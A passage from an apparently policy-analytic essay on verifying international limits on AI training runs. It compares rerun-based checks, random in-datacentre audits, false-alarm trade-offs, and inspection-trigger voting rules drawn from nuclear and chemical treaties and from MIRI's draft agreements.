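Storage is a smaller problem. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, calculate that one copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes about 810 gigabytes. A hundred copies would need 81 terabytes, which they consider modest for a large cluster. Verde's checkpoints also include the training algorithm's running values, which would multiply the storage needed several times. Even so, a state that expected disputes would probably save many checkpoints so that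 each dispute took less computation to resolve.

Making two honest runs match could cost much more. RepOps, the library that makes different chips add in the same order, increased training time by 67% for a model with one billion parameters on an A100, an Nvidia chip older than the H100. On a chip older than the A100, the increase was 374%. An extra 67% on a run like Grok 4's would cost about $330 million. A state would have to pay for the extra training time on every declared run, because it could not know in advance which one a rival would dispute.

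Exact repeatability might require much less extra computing time if both sides used the same hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that it added 1.6% to 8.2% to the training time of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. But one common way of dividing a large model among chips loses most of its communication speed when the results have to repeat exactly. American restrictions on chip exports also make it uncertain whether both sides would have the same hardware.

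Arun and colleagues tested far smaller models than a dispute between states would involve. They measured training on models with 66 million and one billion parameters. They also tried one with eight billion, but could only fine-tune it (adjust a small part of it) because their chips lacked the memory to train it in full. Some recent models have about a trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest model they trained in full.

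A challenger could avoid repeating the full run if the other state handed over two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them. The challenger would train from the first checkpoint on that data and check whether the result matched the second. Repeating one stretch would cost about $25 million if the run were divided into 20 stretches, and about $500,000 if it were divided into 1,000. If the developer had used forbidden data throughout, repeating any stretch would expose it. If the developer had used it in only one stretch out of 20, a single random check would miss it 95% of the time.

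### What the challenger would learn

Anyone who repeats a training run exactly gets a copy of the model, and a checkpoint from late in the run is nearly as valuable. A developer that opened its weights, data and methods to clear itself of cheating could therefore lose its lead to the rival that accused it.

If states exchanged this material for every declared run, a challenger could repeat one privately and accuse its rival only if the results differed. The challenger would spend more on computing but would hardly ever make a groundless accusation. Leading developers are unlikely to agree to this, so the challenger would have to ask for access to a particular run. Because each rerun is expensive, it would choose only a few. The rival would wonder why the challenger had chosen those, and might look for an informant or a leak.

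Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states make so few arms control agreements largely because inspections reveal too much. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see could also help their government in a war or an arms race. In their model, one state might secretly arm while another monitors it. Leaving out a discount for gains that come later, the first state can be expected to comply if

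(*s* + *m* × (1 − *s*)) × *R* ≥ *s* × *A* − *e*.

Here *s* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. *R* is the most the other state can offer for compliance, *A* is the advantage from the new weapons, and *e* is the expense of making them. The expression in brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the attempt succeeds, which in this model everyone notices, or because monitors catch it first.

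Suppose that *s* is 20%, *R* is 10, *A* is 40 and *e* is 1. Monitoring then has to detect at least 63% of attempts. Suppose also that monitoring that detects more than 50% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. No level of monitoring would then satisfy both states. If *A* fell to 30, detecting 38% of attempts would be enough, and the two states could agree on any detection rate between 38% and 50%.

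Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. It had suspended its illegal weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, who wanted to search palaces where Saddam Hussein lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how low its military stocks were. A country behind in AI might likewise not want its rivals to know how far behind it is.

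Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides agreed on much narrower inspections. At one missile plant, they used a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. This worked because the banned missile and the secret one were different objects, whereas checking a declared training run requires the very data and weights that are secret.

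Governments may also accept more risk at some times than others. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states expecting deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification during political uncertainty, such as a change of leader.

### Daley's warning about better monitoring

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the trade-off to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of computing, and a joint secretariat would compare the declarations with records of chip use. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, assumes that both governments value warning of each other's progress. He accepts that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to join.

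He argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Even summary reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. A rival could use AI to combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power-use data, and store them to analyse later with better systems. A state that fears this will hand over less data, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's government will then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

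Measurement cannot determine how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two governments disagreed about how much doubt to accept, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept, a property he calls filterability. He also wants specialists from both sides to test the equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, and to agree in advance on which methods of cheating it has to detect. A sceptic would then need evidence to demand more access. His other proposals are checks during training, a rapid challenge process, and penalties that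 increase gradually, beginning with closer inspection.

These measures would help most if filterability worked, but Daley admits that nobody knows whether it can work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six verification tasks, all much narrower than monitoring a whole country. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. The INF talks suggest that the cycle is not inevitable, since the United States settled for less access than it first demanded and the Soviet Union accepted inspections after long opposing them.

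A full rerun would also be hard to fit into a rapid challenge. On the figures above, it would take more than three months, and by then the developer could have copied and used the model. Daley similarly writes that detecting a prohibited run this late "provides information, not a warning". A useful check would have to examine parts of the run during training.

### Random checks inside the data centre

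Cankaya's system would check small pieces of work without taking them out of the building. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of AI servers, turn it into commitments, which are digital fingerprints of the data, and send only those to the other side. The owner would keep the traffic itself and receive a copy of everything the taps sent, so that it could make sure they were not leaking secrets.

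Later, the other side would choose some of the fingerprints at random. The owner would have to feed the matching records into an audit room in the same data centre. The room would have no connection to outside networks and would contain at least three independent computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each system would compare the records with the fingerprints, repeat the computation and check whether the agreement allowed it. If all their results matched, a very short output would leave the room, perhaps only a list of the fingerprints checked.

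Repeating AI work takes powerful chips that neither side fully trusts. Cankaya therefore proposes having a small, trusted computer give the chips the inputs but not the declared answer. A compromised chip could then match the declared answer only by doing the calculation properly. This is a kind of managed access in which machines take the place of inspectors.

If a share *x* of the records is false and every check of a false record exposes it, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

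1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, since the chance that they all find nothing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The total number of records does not affect this. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the other side needs about 600 checks for the same chance.

A state with 200,000 H100s that secretly used 2,000, or 1%, of them for a year would get about 17.5 million chip-hours, 7% of the Grok 4 estimate. A few hundred checks a year would therefore make it risky to hide a large training run among declared work, though a smaller violation might go undetected.

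Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. So far, the system is a design in a working draft, in which Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes. Many practical questions are unresolved, including how to install and power the devices securely. The audit room would contain rival-controlled equipment that handles model weights and customers' data, so even a tiny leak could matter.

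Training would be harder to monitor than ordinary use of a finished model. A finished model can run on a unit of a few hundred chips, and the taps need only monitor the data going in and out of that unit. During training, chips across a whole cluster constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample this much heavier traffic inside it. Cankaya has shown in software that a computer can exactly reproduce the rounding of a four-billion-parameter model in use, but repeating a large training run would be much more demanding.

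If every training run came with a mathematical proof, nobody would need to challenge it, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that this would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, bringing it to roughly $245 trillion for Grok 4. They think their own design could reduce the extra cost to less than 10% within about three years, but nobody has built it.

### Errors that look like cheating

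In Cankaya's system, a check can fail in three ways. The owner may be unable to produce a record that matches its fingerprint, which counts as the owner's failure. The computation may give a different answer when repeated, either because the owner described it falsely or because of a technical error. Or the computers in the audit room may disagree, in which case they release no result and the parties have to find out why.

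Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover innocent failures, because its monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Suppose that one honest record in 10,000 fails a check through some fault. This rate is only an illustration, but it shows why an inspector might not want to make as many checks as possible:

| Random checks | Chance of finding a false record if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false | Chance of at least one false alarm if all are honest |
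|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The number of failures helps somewhat to distinguish cheating from faults. In 10,000 checks, an honest state would have about one failure, while a state that had falsified 1% of its records would have about 100, though a faulty software update could also cause 100 failures in a day. Repeating a failed check would show whether the audit equipment had made a temporary error. But if the chip that produced the record had made the error, the record would fail every time, just as a deliberately false one would.

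Faults would be a much bigger problem in a dispute over a whole training run, because one wrong number can change every later checkpoint. Suppose chips make one unnoticed error that affects the result per 10 million chip-hours. A run the size of Grok 4's would contain about 25 errors, and the challenger's rerun would contain another 25 in different places. Even if both sides were honest, their results would almost never match. The error rate would have to be about one per 10 billion chip-hours to give a 95% chance that neither run contained an error.

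Verde's referee would trace the mismatch to the first of these errors and correctly identify who made it. It could not determine whether the error was deliberate, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing silent hardware errors from deliberate changes as an unsolved problem. Even if the parties agreed that the error was accidental, the two runs would differ from that point on. If the error was in the declared run, the challenger would have to start again from the developer's next checkpoint and repeat everything after it.

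Cankaya does not say who decides whether a mismatch is an error or malice, which is the most important question he leaves open. He wants the parties to agree on an investigation procedure to settle this, but he considers the procedure partly political and does not design it. He asks specialists what they could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The record there is not very encouraging. The IAEA's samples showed that North Korea's declaration was wrong, but the agency never got the access it needed to find out how much plutonium was missing.

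### When an audit stops being routine

Random audits would avoid several of the problems a dispute would cause. No one would have to repeat a whole run or justify choosing a particular record. As with quota inspections, a check that found nothing wouldn't embarrass anyone. Both sides would also know in advance what an audit could reveal. They would still have to pay for the taps, the guards and the repeatable computing, whether or not anyone cheated.

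The first mismatch that nobody could explain would bring back many of the other problems. The verifier would want to see maintenance logs, neighbouring records and perhaps the chip itself, all of which might go beyond what the owner had agreed to show. An innocent owner might refuse in order to protect its model, and would then look guilty. If the verifier also had secret intelligence that pointed to cheating, it would have to decide whether to reveal it. And if it concluded that the mismatch was deliberate, it would have to accuse its rival and risk being wrong.

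The parties could put off that decision by recording a mismatch without judging it, much as American inspectors in Europe recorded an "ambiguity" and carried on. Cankaya similarly suggests that the parties agree on how many failures in the audit room to tolerate before becoming suspicious, because a device could be rigged to leak a small piece of information by failing.

Extending this allowance to all mismatches would prevent a crisis over every faulty chip, but a cheater would then know how much misuse the parties would tolerate. If they tolerated one mismatch in 10,000 records, a state with 200,000 chips could misuse about 20 of them. Twenty chips would be far too few to train a leading model, but they might be enough to run an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

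## Who may start an inspection and who may block it

A government that finds an unexplained mismatch, or has intelligence pointing to a violation, usually needs someone's permission to look further. One way to compare inspection rules is to count how many governments must be willing to act before inspectors can set out. A New START inspection needed only one. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention also needs only one, because it goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of its council vote to stop it. An inspection under the treaty banning nuclear tests would need 31. An automatic trigger or a random audit would need none.

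### How a test-ban inspection would start

In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, but the difference was smaller than it sounds. If sensors had recorded 100 tremors a year that might have been either earthquakes or explosions, and inspectors had chosen among them at random, a state that hid one test would have had a 93% chance of escaping inspection under the American proposal and a 97% chance under the Soviet one. Better evidence about which tremors to visit would have helped more than four extra inspections.

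The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) sets no annual quota on inspections. Any member country could request one, but at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members would have to approve it, and neither the accuser nor the accused could vote.

The request would have to rest on technical evidence. Some would come from the treaty's monitoring system, which according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues has 337 facilities. These detect tremors, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. A member could also use "relevant technical information" from its national technical means, such as satellites. An informant's word would apparently not be enough by itself. A similar rule for AI would exclude insiders' reports, which might be the best lead to an undeclared run.

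The treaty's Director-General would pass the request to the accused state within six hours and ask for an explanation, which the state would have 72 hours to give. The council would have to decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. If it approved, the inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, which reproduces the US government's analysis of the treaty, explains that speed matters because some effects of a nuclear explosion do not last long, and a delay could prevent inspectors from detecting them. Some negotiators nevertheless wanted the council to wait for formal consultation and technical evaluation. The negotiators agreed to let the consultation run while the council considered the request. A state that was slow to explain itself would therefore risk the council voting before it had heard the explanation.

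Once an inspection began under the treaty, the inspectors would report within 25 days and could continue unless a majority of the whole council, 26 members, voted within 72 hours to stop them. They would need 26 votes in favour to drill for radioactive samples or to stay beyond 60 days. With the longest possible extension, an inspection could last 130 days, compared with 84 hours for a chemical weapons challenge inspection.

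### Why the test ban requires approval

Negotiators called a vote to stop an inspection a "red light" and a vote to approve one a "green light". According to the American analysis, they disagreed for a long time about which to require, and the compromise allowed them to conclude the treaty. Some supporters of the green light wanted a two-thirds majority of 34 votes. The final figure was 30, halfway between that and a simple majority of 26. According to the Acronym Institute, the five recognised nuclear powers met weekly in 1996 to discuss the hardest subjects, including on-site inspections.

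The American analysis does not record why negotiators rejected the red-light rule, but a related dispute suggests one reason. Some states objected to inspection requests based on national technical means because they thought the countries with the best satellites and sensors would use them selectively against others. The United States insisted on allowing such evidence and won. If inspections had also gone ahead unless members voted to stop them, a country with good satellites could have started one almost entirely on its own evidence. The length of the inspections may also have made governments want more control over when one began.

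Abstaining or staying away in effect helps block an inspection under the test ban's rule but helps it go ahead under the chemical weapons rule. Suppose that the accuser and the accused both sit on a 51-member council, so 49 members can vote. Of these, 22 support the inspection, 12 oppose it, and 15 abstain or stay away. The test ban's rule would block the inspection because it requires 30 votes in support. Under the chemical weapons rule, the inspection would go ahead because opponents would need three quarters of the whole council, or 39 votes, to stop it.

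Many council members might well prefer not to take sides. Although at least a third of each region's seats would go to states chosen partly for their nuclear capabilities, such as the number of monitoring stations they host, each region would also fill one seat by alphabetical rotation. The state holding that seat might have no stake in the dispute and much to lose by offending either party.

Requiring a vote to approve an inspection also gives the accuser another way to fail. In the earlier example, the accuser needed to be at least 31% sure. If the council approves only half of all requests, and losing the vote is as embarrassing as finding nothing, the accuser needs to be at least 62% sure.

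Still, there are good arguments for the approving vote. A state that refused an inspection would be defying at least 30 other governments as well as its rival, so it would find it harder to dismiss the matter as a private feud. The vote also screens out requests made in bad faith. The test ban does not require a state to accept two inspections at once, so under a stopping vote, a government friendly to the suspected state could request an inspection of the wrong place and keep inspectors out of the right one for months. Having to win 30 votes first would make this much harder.

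Requiring a vote to approve inspections is also more workable for the test ban than it would be for chemical weapons, because all members can see the data from the test ban's monitoring system. Governments can therefore vote without relying on the accuser's account of secret intelligence. No comparable monitoring system exists for AI training.

No state has been able to use these rules, because the treaty is not in force. The United States has recently accused other countries of secret nuclear tests but could not request an inspection. The treaty takes effect only once certain states have all ratified it, and in 2016 eight of them had not, including the United States and China, according to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history. Until they do, there is no council to vote on a request. Even with the treaty in force, the United States would need technical evidence that a test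 had taken place and 30 governments willing to act on it.

### MIRI's two drafts for AI

MIRI, which published Cankaya's paper on random audits, has also produced two draft agreements to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at every mental task. Both would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require states to keep all but the smallest clusters of AI chips in declared, monitored data centres. Both also include challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the drafts would require a vote to approve each inspection, whereas the Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a vote stops it.

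*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an international agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and the other ten members would be elected for two years. A majority of the council, presumably eight votes, would have to approve a challenge inspection. A member state could request one, or the council could act on the agency's own analysis of intelligence it received, in which case no state would have to make an accusation.

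The accused state would have to give access within 24 hours of the agency calling for an inspection. Until then, officials from the agency or from member states could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is much stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state up to five days to grant access to an undeclared site and does not let inspectors search people or private cars.

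Each country would have to accept at most 20 challenge inspections a year. New START allowed a similar number, 18, but the United States and Russia could use their quotas without anyone's approval, whereas each of these inspections would need a vote. The accused state would also have to approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors acceptable to both sides, because without them a state could delay an inspection past the 24-hour deadline by objecting to names.

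The draft does not prevent the accused from voting if it has a seat on the council. To defeat a request, it would need seven other members to vote no, abstain or stay away. A boycott would take only six members in total, because the council needs two thirds of its members present to do business. The other nine could not hold a vote even if they all wanted an inspection.

MIRI's November 2025 version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections. But its council would begin with only the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection would need consensus. Nothing in the rules excludes the accused from the decision, so either country could block an inspection of itself or an ally.

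The same consensus rule appears to cover a finding that a country has broken the agreement, so the accused country could block that too. It could also keep inspectors out without breaking any rule, because this draft gives it the right to vote against an inspection. North Korea's refusal in 1993, by contrast, was itself a violation.

Scher and colleagues rely on other ways of checking the two powers. Inspectors would have continuing access to declared data centres. Each power would also use its own intelligence agencies to verify compliance, and would receive everything the agreement's technical body learned. If either had credible evidence that the other was trying to develop superintelligence, the draft would allow it to take "protective actions", from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

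These measures might well deter an open violation. They would be less useful when the accuser only suspects a violation inside a closed building, which is when a challenge inspection would help most. If the accused blocked the inspection, the accuser would have to tolerate the doubt or consider much harsher measures on weak evidence.

The two powers might still insist on consensus, for understandable reasons. No agreement would work without both countries, a fact Scher and colleagues want the council to reflect, and neither is likely to let other governments send inspectors into its most secret laboratories. The book's draft acknowledges that some states might not trust an international agency with so much authority.

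A two-member council cannot adopt the usual rule that bars the accuser and the accused from voting, because nobody would be left to vote. If inspections needed the council's approval, none could take place, and if they went ahead unless the council voted to stop them, none could be blocked. An agreement between two powers therefore has to choose between a right to inspect and a right to refuse, unless it brings in someone else to decide.

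| Rule | Who must act for an inspection to begin | Who can lawfully prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| New START quota | One government | Nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One government | 31 of 41 council members, voting together |
| Test-ban treaty | The accuser and 30 council members | 20 to 22 of 51 council members, by not voting in favour |
| MIRI's book draft | Eight council members, with or without an accuser | Eight of 15 council members by not voting in favour, or six by staying away |
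| MIRI's November 2025 draft | Both the United States and China | Either one |

### Letting a measurement start the inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest triggering inspections automatically through a monitoring network that collects information on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and data that companies volunteer. They have not worked out what would count as an anomaly, and they list calibrating the triggers among the remaining tasks.

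That calibration would be difficult, because violations are likely to be much rarer than harmless oddities. Suppose two countries have 500 declared data centres each, and monitors compare each centre's electricity use with its declared work once a month, for a total of 12,000 checks a year. Cheating takes place at one data centre for three months and at none of the others. The table shows what might happen with three alarm settings. The rates are invented, but any real alarm would involve a similar trade-off.

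| Setting | False-alarm rate per check | Chance of detecting the cheater each month | Chance of detecting it within three months | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 80% | 99% | 120 | 2% |
| Medium | 0.1% | 40% | 78% | 12 | 9% |
| Cautious | 0.01% | 10% | 27% | About 1 | 20% |

The sensitive alarm would almost certainly catch the cheater, but it would also trigger 120 inspections of honest data centres a year. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections per country would allow only 40. The medium alarm would fit within the limit and still catch the cheater more often than not. But only one in 11 of its alarms would be real, so the parties would probably want a simpler check, such as a request for records, before sending a team.

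A cheater that knew how much extra electricity use would set off the alarm could stay just below that level. Keeping the level secret would make this harder, but then the inspected state could not tell whether an alarm was genuine or its rival had just wanted a look inside. A state could also set off false alarms on purpose until the inspectors had used up their visits or everyone had stopped taking the alarms seriously.

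Automatic triggers would therefore shift part of the argument to how sensitive the alarm should be. That is an improvement, because the parties could have that argument before anyone was under suspicion, and the same setting would apply to both. They would have to repeat the argument, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change so quickly that inspection rules would need continuous revision. A government that proposed a more sensitive alarm after receiving intelligence about its rival would come close to accusing it.

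MIRI's drafts deal with a similar problem in setting limits on training. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the parties adopted the same rule for alarms, either the United States or China could undo a change on its own under the November 2025 draft, but would need allies to do so under the book's draft.

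The parties might also disagree about what an alarm meant. A data centre may use more electricity than expected because of hot weather, a faulty cooling system or a sudden rise in a customer's demand. Anyone who has to judge whether the explanation is good enough is in much the same position as an IAEA official deciding whether a state's information is inadequate.

Under the test ban treaty, governments would interpret the monitoring signals, and one of them would still have to request an inspection. According to Arms Control Today, the treaty's data centre would use agreed criteria to filter out events that looked non-nuclear, but it would also have to give members all the raw data. The treaty's staff could not state any conclusion about whether a member had complied, according to the American analysis.

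A fully automatic trigger would send inspectors before anyone had judged the accused state's explanation. That state would then have to persuade others to call off the visit, whereas otherwise its rival would have to persuade them to approve it. This would help the inspectors, but each side would have to accept many visits to data centres that were following the rules.

### One suspected run under four rules

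Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, as MIRI proposes. Country A declares a run of 8 × 10²³ operations at a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run should occupy about 780 of them for 30 days. Country B then receives intelligence that the run used 2,340 chips for that time. If so, the run was three times as large as declared and well over the limit.

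If an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, Country B has to make an accusation but needs no one's support. Country A's friends are unlikely to find the three-quarters majority they need to stop the inspection. Under the chemical weapons rules, A must bring inspectors to the perimeter of a declared site within 24 hours, so it cannot delay them for long, but it can obstruct them more effectively inside. Managed access allows a state to log off computers, and here the computers hold the evidence. The inspectors could count 20,000 chips without learning how many were used in the training run. B would then have to persuade the council that A had concealed a violation rather than protected a legitimate secret.

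The test ban's rule requires an approving vote, so B would have to convince 30 other governments. B might need to show them its intelligence, which could reveal its sources to A. Every government that preferred to stay out of the dispute would help A, so A would not have to convince anyone that it was innocent.

The book's draft offers an easier first step. A state must report a run of this size before starting it, provide the code, and give the agency supervised access to the data. The agency can also ask for checkpoints. Its staff could use this material to investigate the declared size without a vote, but they would have to decide to do so. If they do not respond to a report within 30 days, the run can go ahead. A could stall by handing over incomplete material. The agency could refuse permission for a run that had not begun, but refusing would be of little use once the run was finished.

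Under the November 2025 draft, B could ask A for an explanation, which A would have to give within five days. If B found the explanation unconvincing and proposed a challenge inspection, A could vote no. B would then have to rely on the inspectors already in the data centre, who could check the size of the run only if the agreement let them see enough.

**With an automatic trigger**, nobody would have to accuse A, but the alarm might not go off. The extra 1,560 chips are 7.8% of those in the data centre. An alarm set to go off when 5% more chips are busy than declared would detect them, but one set at 10% would not. B could not use its intelligence to set off the alarm, and if it asked for a lower threshold, A might guess why. If the alarm did go off, A could claim that the extra chips had been serving customers. Either the inspectors would go in anyway, or someone would have to decide whether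 to believe A.

A random audit also requires no accusation. If A misreported the work of 7.8% of its chips for the whole month, 37 random checks of that month's records would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If the auditors chose from a full year's records and the other months were accurate, only 0.65% of the records would be false, and the auditors would need about 460 checks for the same chance. Both figures assume that a check always exposes a false record. A could stall by claiming that records were missing or that equipment had failed. B would not have to decide whether to accuse A until a check had failed.

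An audit would miss the extra chips if they were in an undeclared building. A cluster of 1,560 chips outside a declared data centre would itself violate both MIRI drafts, but B would still have to find the building and get someone inside.
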